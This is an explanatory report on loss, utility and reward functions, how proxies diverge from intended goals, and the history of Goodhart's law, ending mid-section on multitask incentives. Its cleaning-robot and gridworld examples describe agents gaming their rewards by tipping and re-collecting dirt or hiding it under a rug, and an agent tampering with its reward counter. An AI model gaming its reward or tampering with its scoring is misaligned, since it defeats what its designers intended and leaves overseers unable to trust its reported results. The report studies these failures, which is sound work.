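# Utility, loss and reward functions as definitions of goals, and how proxies diverge from what was intended

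## Loss, utility and reward functions, and how they miss what was meant

In machine learning and decision theory, an objective function assigns a number to each possible prediction, choice or outcome, so that an algorithm can search for the one with the best number. A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. A utility function ranks outcomes by how much someone prefers them. A reward function scores an agent (a system that acts) as it goes along.

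What designers want is usually harder to write down than any of these functions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the word *specification* for conveying to a learning system what its designers would like it to do. Describing which tiles of a picture contain a traffic light is fairly easy, but describing a helpful answer or a well-kept house in exact mathematical terms is hard, so designers settle for a substitute. Their *intended objective* is what they want the system to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *proxy objective*, or proxy, is the measurable function that the algorithm optimizes instead. The two tend to agree on the behaviour the designers had in mind when they chose the proxy, but they can diverge on behaviour the designers had not thought of.

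### Who supplies the number, and what happens to it

Suppose a neural network predicts that a bus journey will take 34 minutes, and it takes 30. A common loss is the squared error, here (34 − 30)² = 16. A prediction of 31 would have a loss of 1. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook on neural networks, defines a loss function as a differentiable function of the prediction and the right answer that is lower for better predictions. The designer chooses the function, and the right answers come from the training data. Because the function is differentiable, the training algorithm can work out which direction to change each adjustable number in the network to lower the loss. Gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes in those directions until the average loss over the training data is small.

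Even the training loss is a proxy. *Learning Effective Loss Functions Efficiently* (2019) says that optimizing it is "rarely (if ever) the ultimate goal". People want a model that makes few mistakes on new cases, and the measure of error they care about may be only loosely related to the loss.

A utility function belongs to the person whose preferences it describes, or to an analyst modelling that person. It gives a number to each outcome, and its expected value ranks uncertain prospects. If three outcomes have utilities 10, 6 and 0, a coin toss between the best and the worst has an expected utility of 5, so the person would rather have the middle outcome for certain. A planning program that holds such a function computes the expected utility of each option open to it and picks the highest. (The utility theorem of 1944 gives the conditions on preferences under which such numbers exist.)

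Reward functions come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number after each step or each finished answer, and the algorithm adjusts the agent to increase the expected total. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as a case of maximizing expected utility and notes that the procedure relies on the user to define the reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe three sources of reward now used for language models: a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer; another AI system acting as judge; and an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for computer code. We can call whatever assigns the score the *grader*.

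A loss compares an output with the right answer, while a reward only scores what the agent did. Because the reward doesn't show what would have scored higher, the agent has to find better behaviour by trial and error, and it learns nothing about behaviour it never tries.

### Policies, returns and visit counts

At each step the agent is in some *state* (where a robot stands, what lies on the floor) and takes an *action*. It then receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. The *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, by which it chooses actions. The *return* is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

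G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17, so discounting favours finishing sooner. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. When a run has a fixed, known length, designers can set γ to 1 and add up the rewards.

The same total has a second form, and much of the theory depends on it. Instead of following the run step by step, count how often each action occurs in each state. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, define the *visit count* of a state s and action a as the expected discounted number of times the policy takes a in s:

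μ(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ × 1(Sₜ = s and Aₜ = a) ]

Here E is the average over possible runs, and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Exactly one pair of state and action occurs at each step, so grouping the rewards by pair instead of by step leaves the total unchanged:

expected return = Σ r(s, a) × μ(s, a), summed over all states and actions

The formula multiplies each reward by its visit count and adds up the results. For runs of fixed length, *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses an undiscounted version, in which the counts are the expected numbers of visits at each time step.

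Laroche and colleagues illustrate the formula with an agent that has one state and two actions, "go on" and "stop". Its policy is to go on a set number of times and then stop. If it goes on twice and γ = 0.9, the discounted visit count is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for "go on" and 0.9² = 0.81 for "stop". With a reward of 3 for going on and 10 for stopping, the expected return is 3 × 1.9 + 10 × 0.81 = 13.8. Adding the discounted rewards step by step gives the same total, 3 + 2.7 + 8.1.

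A different policy ignores the number of steps taken and always goes on with probability 1.9/2.71, or about 70%. Its runs vary in length, but it has the same visit counts as the policy that counts steps, so it earns the same expected return whatever rewards the two actions receive. Laroche and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every policy has the same visit counts as some memoryless policy. A designer who wanted runs of exactly three steps (go on, go on, stop) could not single them out with a reward on these states and actions, which suggests that some aims do not fit this format.

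Expected return is therefore linear in the visit counts. According to *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025), when there are finitely many states and actions, the visit counts that policies can achieve form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid with no dents. The best policy is the one whose visit counts lie furthest in the direction the reward function sets.

### A cleaning robot

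A robot has 100 steps in a room with ten pieces of dirt. Reaching and collecting a piece takes five steps. The designers' intended objective is the number of pieces off the floor at the end, from 0 to 10. As a proxy, they give the robot a reward of 1 each time it collects a piece. The robot can also tip a piece back onto the floor in one step and collect it again on the spot in one more. Rewards are not discounted because the run has a fixed length.

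| Policy | Collections | Tippings | Proxy | Dirt off the floor at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean everything and stop | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Clean everything, then tip out and re-collect | 35 | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Collect one piece, then tip it out and re-collect it | 48 | 47 | 48 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the first collection takes five steps. The remaining 95 steps allow 47 rounds of tipping and collecting, with one step left over, and the other nine pieces of dirt stay where they were. An optimizer that compares policies by their proxy return ranks this policy highest. Cleaning the room first and then running the loop would score lower, because collecting a fresh piece takes five steps and earns 1 point, while five steps in the loop earn 2.5 points on average.

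We can also use the visit counts to repair the reward. Collections minus tippings equals the amount of dirt removed from the floor, so a reward of +1 for collecting and −1 for tipping would give the three policies 10, 10 and 1. But a designer would only include the penalty if they had thought of tipping.

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warned that an agent rewarded for the amount of dirt it cleaned up would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from a later edition of their textbook, describes an agent that dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. The chapter recommends basing the measure on what one wants in the environment, for instance by awarding a point for each clean square at each time step.

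A real learner might not find the loop. Suppose it picks among six actions at random, and only one is correct at each step. On average, it completes a given five-step collection once in 7,776 attempts, and only one in 36 of those completions is followed immediately by a tipping and a second collection. If training stops early, or the robot gets into the habit of moving on to the next piece, it may never get reward from the loop. It then cleans the room and scores 10 on both measures, so the designers have good reason to think their proxy is sound. A stronger learner with the same reward function would find the loop and expose the flaw in the proxy.

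In some environments, though, the bad behaviour can be easier to find than the intended one. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The simulated robot can carry dirt to the bin or throw a rug over it. The proxy is the number of cells that a cheap sensor does not register as dirty, so an untouched room already scores 20 and the maximum is 24. Trained on that signal for 500 runs, the robot ended with a sensor score of 23 and nothing in the bin. Covering dirt takes one action, which random exploration finds immediately, while delivery takes a long chain of correct moves. Osei then penalized both covering dirt and ending a run with undelivered dirt, and gave the learner recorded demonstrations of delivery. The robot stopped using the rug and delivered two of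 the four pieces of dirt. Osei trained on a single layout, so the result is better evidence that this failure can happen than of how often it does. It does show the limits of the textbook's advice, because Osei's proxy was very nearly a count of clean squares and still failed when the sensor could not detect dirt under a rug.

### The goal a trained system ends up with

Training does not guarantee that the robot will do even what its proxy rewards, as it has in the examples so far. Suppose the designers adopt the repaired reward, but all the dirt in the training rooms happens to be on carpets. A robot that seeks out dirt and a robot that runs its suction over carpets receive the same reward there, so training may produce either. The two behave differently in a room with dirt on bare boards.

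*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three objectives: the ideal objective, which the designers have in mind; the design objective, which they use to build the system; and the revealed objective, which best describes what the system then does. In this report, these are called the intended objective, the proxy and the learned goal. Specification fails when the proxy differs from the intended objective, and learning fails when the learned goal differs from the proxy. A failure of learning that arises from a correct reward is called goal misgeneralization.

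*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the widely used terms *outer alignment*, the problem of matching the loss function to what the programmers intend, and *inner alignment*, the problem of matching the trained system's own objective to the loss function. The paper concerns trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach some goal. Shah and colleagues define a learned goal more broadly, as a task that the system's behaviour can be viewed as solving. The network need not contain a representation of that task or a desire to accomplish it.

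*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that both failures can occur in one system. They need different fixes. Training in more varied rooms might fix the carpet robot but wouldn't stop the tipping loop. A penalty for tipping stops the loop, but it doesn't change how the carpet robot behaves.

### Reward hacking, reward tampering and Goodhart's law

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy through behaviour that fails the intended objective. The tipping loop and the rug are both examples. Many sources prefer the term *specification gaming*, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their example is a student who copies the homework answers and gets the marks without learning the material. Usage is loose, and Wang and colleagues list reward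 tampering and goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and related terms for reward hacking.

This behaviour also occurs outside toy rooms. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, 16 of them new and first-hand. It distinguishes systems that satisfy the letter of a training signal from systems that break out of the limits their developers thought the training environment imposed. It gives the example of a household robot trained to minimize visible clutter, which might hide things under tables.

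*Reward tampering* means changing the process that computes the reward, as opposed to exploiting a flaw in what that process rewards. The cleaning robot would be tampering if it wrote to the memory where its counter is stored and set the total to a million. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can't reach the reward computation, but a program running on a real computer may be able to. Specifying the reward better doesn't prevent tampering. The repaired reward, +1 and −1, is as easy to overwrite as the original, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that directly influencing the feedback mechanism can earn high reward under any reward function.

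*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people use it as a target. Wang and colleagues describe how this happens in training. Early on, outputs that score high on the proxy are better. Strong optimization then pushes the policy towards outputs that are rare in the grader's training data, where the score no longer tracks quality. The same happens with the cleaning robot. While learners are weak, each extra collection means one more piece of dirt off the floor, so the counter is a good measure up to 10. A better optimizer can raise the count to 48, but then only 1 piece of dirt ends up off the floor. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports from numerous studies that more capable models can do worse at the intended task because they do better at the specified one.

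## Can one number express a goal? From the utility theorem of 1944 to the reward hypothesis

Even a designer who knows exactly what they want must express it in the form the algorithm accepts, a single number for each outcome or each step. Some goals may not fit that form. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer to which goals fit, for numbers assigned to outcomes, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Reinforcement learning researchers took up the same question for step-by-step rewards some sixty years later.

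### The utility theorem

The theorem concerns choices between *lotteries*, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Write A ≽ B if a person likes A at least as much as B, and A ~ B if they are indifferent. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern put four conditions, or axioms, on the person's preferences:

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
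|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both) | The person can compare any two lotteries |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Preferences do not run in a circle |
| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any p between 0 and 1 | Mixing the same third option into both sides leaves the ranking alone |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p | Some mixture of the better and the worse option is exactly as good as the middle one |

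Independence is the least obvious of the four axioms. Bowling, Martin and colleagues illustrate it in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023) with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. One gives an apple on heads and the other gives a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads is.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

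A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and

u(pA + (1 − p)C) = p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(C).

So the person ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Continuity also gives a way to measure utility. Let A be the best outcome and C the worst, with u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The utility of another outcome B is the chance of A, with C otherwise, that the person would value exactly as much as getting B for certain. If that chance is 70%, then u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. If it is 40% for another outcome D, then u(D) = 0.4. A coin toss between B and D has an expected utility of 0.55, so someone who obeys the axioms must prefer it to a 50% chance of A with C otherwise, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

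The endpoints are arbitrary. If u(A) were 100 and u(C) were 20, u(B) would be 76 and every choice would stay the same. A utility of 76 has no meaning on its own, and neither does a reward of 7. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare such numbers to words, with the preference ordering they represent as their meaning.

The numbers come from preferences the person already has, and the theorem does not determine which preferences to have. Someone who prefers filthy floors to clean ones can satisfy all four axioms, so the axioms do not help a designer decide what a cleaning robot should aim for.

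### Two claims about reward

In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward that the agent receives at each step.

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a bolder claim in *Reward is Enough* (2021), that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Sutton's hypothesis is about whether rewards can express goals, while this one is about what an agent would have to learn to collect a reward. In their example, an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it gathers, and to gather many it may have to understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help. They also expected a single number to handle complicated aims, since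 it could represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a weighted combination can miss the best compromise. Suppose a self-driving taxi has three policies. The first scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third, a compromise, scores 4 and 4. If safety has a weight w between 0 and 1 and speed has a weight of 1 − w, the first two policies score 10w and 10(1 − w), and one of these is always at least 5. The compromise always scores 4, so no weighting selects it. But a taxi that tossed a coin before each trip to choose between the first two policies would average 5 for both safety and speed, which is better than the compromise. The objection is therefore much stronger for someone who cares how each trip goes than for someone who cares only about averages.

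Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoidance of pain, and the rate at which an animal trades one for another changes with its condition. But they also say that evolution, which produced those animals, optimizes a single objective, reproductive fitness. They accept that an agent trained on one number might likewise develop several internal objectives, and that one number is enough for learning and imitation. These concessions leave much of the claim about intelligence unrefuted. Their case is stronger on safety. The pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes every available resource to make paperclips. They also argue that an agent with a separate score for each aim would be easier to adjust and to question when something goes wrong.

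### Tasks that no step-by-step reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, turned Sutton's hypothesis into a question that can be settled by proof. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through a reward function. The reward is *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state), not on earlier ones. Alice's task can be a set of acceptable policies, all of which should score higher than any policy outside the set; a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked; or a similar ranking of *trajectories*, the sequences of states and actions that occur in a run.

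For each form, they prove that some environments contain tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their simplest examples have two states and two actions, a and b. The four deterministic policies are aa, ab, ba and bb, where the first letter is the action in state 1 and the second is the action in state 2. In one example, Alice accepts any policy except bb, and wants the three acceptable ones to be equally good and better than bb.

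Take the simplest layout, in which the agent acts once in state 1 and then once in state 2, whatever it does. The returns are

V(aa) = r(1, a) + γr(2, a)

V(ab) = r(1, a) + γr(2, b)

V(ba) = r(1, b) + γr(2, a)

V(bb) = r(1, b) + γr(2, b)

The first and last lines add up to the same total as the middle two, so V(aa) + V(bb) = V(ab) + V(ba). If the first three policies all have value v, then v + V(bb) = 2v, so V(bb) = v. Alice therefore cannot make the three good policies optimal without making the bad one optimal too.

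The same result holds when actions affect the agent's next state, as long as the agent reaches both states. Since ab is optimal, b must be a best action in state 2; otherwise the agent could raise its return by switching. Since ba is optimal, b must also be a best action in state 1. A policy that takes a best action in every state is optimal, so bb is optimal. With a Markov reward, whether b is a good choice in state 2 cannot depend on what the agent did in state 1.

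Alice can avoid this problem by letting the good policies differ in value. Without discounting, a reward of 1 for each a and 0 for each b gives aa a value of 2, ab and ba a value of 1, and bb a value of 0, so all three acceptable policies beat bb. Letting the values differ doesn't help in the example that Abel and colleagues use to prove their theorem, where she wants each action used exactly once, so that only ab and ba are acceptable. In the simple layout, the values of ab and ba always add up to the same total as those of aa and bb, so ab and ba can't both beat aa and bb. Google DeepMind (2021) gives a more natural case, a robot that should circle an obstacle either clockwise or counterclockwise. A clockwise move is right only if the robot was already going clockwise, and a Markov reward cannot take that into account.

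To estimate how often no reward function can express a task, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. They tested each set with an algorithm based on visit counts. Expected return is linear in these counts, so each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a standard solver can find suitable rewards or establish that none exist. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. These shares are a poor guide to practice because random sets of policies are not the tasks people want done. Abel and Ho's informal restatement of the theorem covers every finite environment, which is too strong because an environment with only one policy has no inexpressible tasks.

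The result also depends on what counts as a task. If Alice wants one deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, she can assign a reward of 1 to each action it would take and 0 to any other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, acknowledge that every such policy is expressible and call the problem "rather trivial" under that definition. They prefer to treat a task as a ranking of all policies, because learners in complex environments rarely find the best one. A reward that correctly identifies only the best policy may misrank the policies that training produces.

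### A fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues asked what conditions preferences must meet for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. They defined a *history* as the complete sequence of what an agent observes and does, and treated a goal as a preference over lotteries of histories.

If the reward may depend on the whole history, the four old axioms are enough. They guarantee a utility u for every history, and the designer can define the reward for each new step as the utility of the history with that step minus the utility of the history without it. Over a run, the intermediate terms cancel:

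[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + [u(h₃) − u(h₂)] = u(h₃) − u(h₀)

The total reward equals the utility of the final history, up to a constant. This makes the hypothesis true but nearly trivial, because the running total just restates the utility. Defining reward this way also requires a complete memory of the past, which the agent and the designer may both lack.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the lottery A with t placed in front of every history. The axiom requires that each t have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

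[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

This looks forbidding, but it simplifies once we take expected utilities and multiply both sides by 1 + γ(t):

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B)

The left side of the last line involves only A and the right side only B. Both must therefore equal a quantity that depends on t alone. Call it r(t), and for any history h

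u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

If the utility of the empty history is 0, applying the formula repeatedly gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …, which is the return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences can be represented in this form exactly when they satisfy all five axioms.

In plain terms, a step may shrink the gap between two futures, by the same proportion for every pair, but it may not reverse the gap or create one where there was none. A preference for keeping promises breaks this rule. I may not care whether I phone a friend tonight, but I care a good deal if I promised this morning that I would. The task of using each action exactly once also breaks it, because changing the action in state 1 reverses which action is better in state 2.

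Opinions differ on what this settled. Skalse and Abate titled an earlier workshop paper *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) calls the hypothesis "axiomatically settled" by Bowling and colleagues, who say they neither affirm nor refute it. The disagreement is over whether a preference that breaks one of the axioms still counts as a goal, not over the mathematics.

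Designers can often restore the fifth axiom by adding information to the state. If the state records that a promise is outstanding, a Markov reward can penalize breaking it. Abel and Ho list several richer ways to write goals, including *reward machines*, which track what has happened so far and assign rewards accordingly. The designer has to know in advance which parts of the past matter. The cleaning robot failed for a different reason. The repaired reward, with its penalty for tipping, expresses the task exactly, but it was hard to find among all the rewards that can be written.

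### Risk, and what could have happened

Most people would take 5 points for certain over an even chance of 11 points or nothing, although the gamble yields 5.5 points on average. The utility theorem allows this preference. For example, if utility is the square root of the total points, the certain option has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66.

A Markov reward has more difficulty expressing risk aversion. Under the square-root rule, the first point is worth 1 and the second only 0.41, even if the agent earns both by the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if two reward functions rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, and γ is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A new Markov reward therefore can't make the old return risk-averse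 while keeping the same ranking, so Silver and colleagues' remark about attitudes to risk fails in this setting.

Adding information to the state helps here too. If the state includes the running total, the designer can set each step's reward to the change in the total's square root. Bowling and colleagues recommend this kind of remedy for risk-sensitive goals. Abel and Ho cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues in which the agent tracks such a total to keep its return within a chosen range.

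Memory does not help with instructions about what *could* happen. Skalse and Abate's example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". Two robots in different buildings may have identical histories, but if a door has locked behind one of them, only the other can return. Designers who know a building can list the states with no way back and penalize them. But Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from trivial cases, no single ordinary reward expresses such an instruction in every environment. They argue that making a separate list for each building defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents pursue a task in places nobody has mapped.

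### Limits and disasters

Some people want to maximize one thing while keeping another within bounds. Say a taxi operator wants as many trips as possible with at most one scrape a week on average. Plan A gives 50 trips and one scrape a week. Plan B gives 80 trips but two scrapes, so the operator prefers A. Now suppose a coin flip decides each week whether the taxi follows the plan or stays in the garage. Plan A then averages 25 trips and half a scrape, while plan B averages 40 trips and one scrape, which is within the limit. The operator now prefers B, and this reversal violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that constrained objectives do not always fit their notion of a goal. But an operator with a legal limit on average damage may not consider the reversal irrational.

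Skalse and Abate show that a single reward can express a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if that ranking is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of them. Apart from degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot express the goals of maximizing the worst score across objectives, meeting as many targets as possible, or putting one objective strictly ahead of another.

Strict priority breaks continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it is worse than any safe alternative. A gamble between a good safe outcome and this disaster is then worse than a mediocre safe outcome unless the good outcome is certain. Continuity requires a probability at which the gamble and the mediocre outcome are equally good, and there is none. Two numbers can represent these preferences: the probability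 of staying safe, and the expected utility given safety, which matters only when options tie on the first. With such pairs, there is always a policy that takes a fixed action in each state and is optimal from every starting point, whereas a constrained problem may require random actions and a different policy for each start.

Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priority suits only aims that nobody would trade off, which may be uncommon. A taxi that put safety strictly first would accept any delay for the slightest reduction in risk, so its second number would rarely affect its choices. The usual alternative, a large but finite penalty, satisfies the axioms but allows a big enough gain elsewhere to outweigh the danger.

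### Values that do not compare, and preferences as a target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject completeness. They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a prosperous one without political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. If two jobs are equally good, a slightly higher salary settles the choice, but a slightly higher income abroad may leave this person as torn as before. A single number cannot represent this, because two options with equal utility stop being equal as soon as one of them improves.

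Bowling and colleagues point out that completeness allows indifference, and that economists have developed versions of the theory without this axiom since Aumann's work in 1962. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, for example, giving each option a range of utilities instead of a single value, so that options with overlapping ranges can remain unranked. An agent must still do something when it faces such a choice. A single reward would decide it without anyone noticing, while a representation that leaves some options unranked could lead the system to ask a person to decide.

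*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* more broadly criticizes what it calls the *preferentist* approach, which takes satisfying people's preferences as the aim of alignment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or health, and that a preference ranking leaves these out. Without the reasons, a system has little basis for extending someone's preferences to new situations in ways that person would endorse. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the same objection to preference orderings and proposes "thick models of value" that include the justification. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods for training language models on human preferences treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging.

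There are replies to parts of this case. People's choices depart from expected utility in well-documented ways, but Bowling and colleagues distinguish someone's goals from the behaviour used to pursue them, so bad choices don't show that the goals are incoherent. Abel and Ho suspect that any account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference relation. That may be right, but it would not tell a designer which preferences to use, and the critics' case is strong on this point. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions are useful because they are compact, and that learned rewards can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another.

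For broader systems, they propose aligning each one with standards suited to its role, such as the standards for a good general-purpose assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. This changes the intended objective more than it changes the mathematics. Developers who use reinforcement learning to train an assistant to meet the standards must still score its answers, and the score will be a proxy for the standards.

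## Early warnings about measures used as targets, 1960 to 1997

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about optimizing the wrong score in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He described programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener thought that learning machines might one day control the launch of weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy.

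Wiener concluded that if we use a machine that we can't efficiently interfere with once it has started, we had better be quite sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". We may be unable to interfere efficiently even with a machine that has an off switch, because we may not know when to press it. The factory owner could have stopped the machines at any time, but he learned six months too late that he should have.

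### Rewards in offices, armies and schools

Wiener relied on imagined machines and fairy tales about wishes that come true too literally, but people who studied organizations had real cases. The management scholar Steven Kerr collected several in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). In one, an insurance company wanted its staff to pay claims accurately and judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complain about underpayment but seldom about overpayment, so the staff's unwritten rule was to pay when in doubt.

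Kerr also compared American soldiers in the Second World War with those in Vietnam. In the Second World War, soldiers went home once their side had won, which gave them a reason to fight. Soldiers in Vietnam went home after a fixed tour of duty, so they had a reason to stay out of danger until it ended. Their reward had never depended on winning, so this was not a case of a measure breaking down. Kerr claimed that people do what brings rewards, and that organizations often reward something other than what they hope for. He listed managers' fascination with criteria that look objective as one of the causes.

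The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. This became known as Campbell's law. In Texarkana, for example, private contractors gave schoolchildren extra lessons and were paid according to how much each child's test score rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought that such tests could be good indicators of achievement when teachers aimed at general competence, but not once scores became the goal.

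Police work supplied evidence for the second half of the law. Departments wanted a high clearance rate, the share of reported crimes they had solved, and pursuing it distorted both the rate and the sentences criminals received. Campbell cites research by Jerome Skolnick, who found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some he hadn't committed.

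Campbell did not think corruption was inevitable. The census and the cost-of-living index seemed fairly resistant to it, and an outside evaluator had exposed the contractors in Texarkana.

### Goodhart's footnote

The economist Charles Goodhart worked at the Bank of England when it became interested in the quantity of money. In *Whither Now?* (1997), he recalls estimating how much money people would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. By 1970 the relationship looked stable, and the Bank adopted a broad measure of money that included interest-bearing deposits. It also used the finding to argue against direct limits on bank lending, reasoning that if demand for money was predictable, the Bank could control it through interest rates alone.

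The Bank of England removed its limits on bank lending in 1971. Banks began to compete for deposits by offering higher interest, and in 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than the estimated relationship predicted. A narrower measure of money, which the Bank had not preferred, remained predictable. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries, the relationship that broke down worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen.

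Goodhart stated his law in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Australia in 1975. *Goodhart's law* (2018), another first-person account, gives the wording as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. It describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation, and contrasts it with the Lucas critique, a more developed argument in economics that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one.

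Goodhart attributes much of the British breakdown to the competition that followed the reform. Because the rules for banks changed at the same time, the episode is weak evidence that targeting alone spoils a measure. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that the Bank relied on a regularity to justify the reform, and the reform then helped to destroy that regularity.

The familiar slogan "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the audit of British universities. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less the grade distinguishes one student from another.

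Goodhart wrote that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. Strathern's slogan is broader, since it covers every measure and allows no exceptions. Taken literally, it is false, because the cleaning robot's repaired reward, which penalizes tipping, remains a good measure however hard the robot optimizes it.

Recent writing on AI sometimes invokes Goodhart's law for even broader claims. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers cannot locate in advance the point at which further optimization of a proxy becomes harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimization. Goodhart's observation about money cannot support such a broad conclusion, which the paper bases on later mathematical results.

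### Paying for one task out of two

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that a target can do harm even when the measure is accurate and nobody cheats. In the simplest version of their model, a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. A teacher's tasks might be raising test scores and encouraging curiosity.

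The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured work. The worker puts more effort into the measured task until the bonus for one more unit no longer outweighs the added fatigue or lost leisure. They do only as much of the unmeasured task as they are willing to do for no extra pay. If effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, because both draw on the same time and attention, a higher bonus raises effort on the measured task and lowers it on the unmeasured one.

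Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on each task, and let k be the effort lost on the second task for each unit gained on the first. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus is

bonus = B₁ − k × B₂

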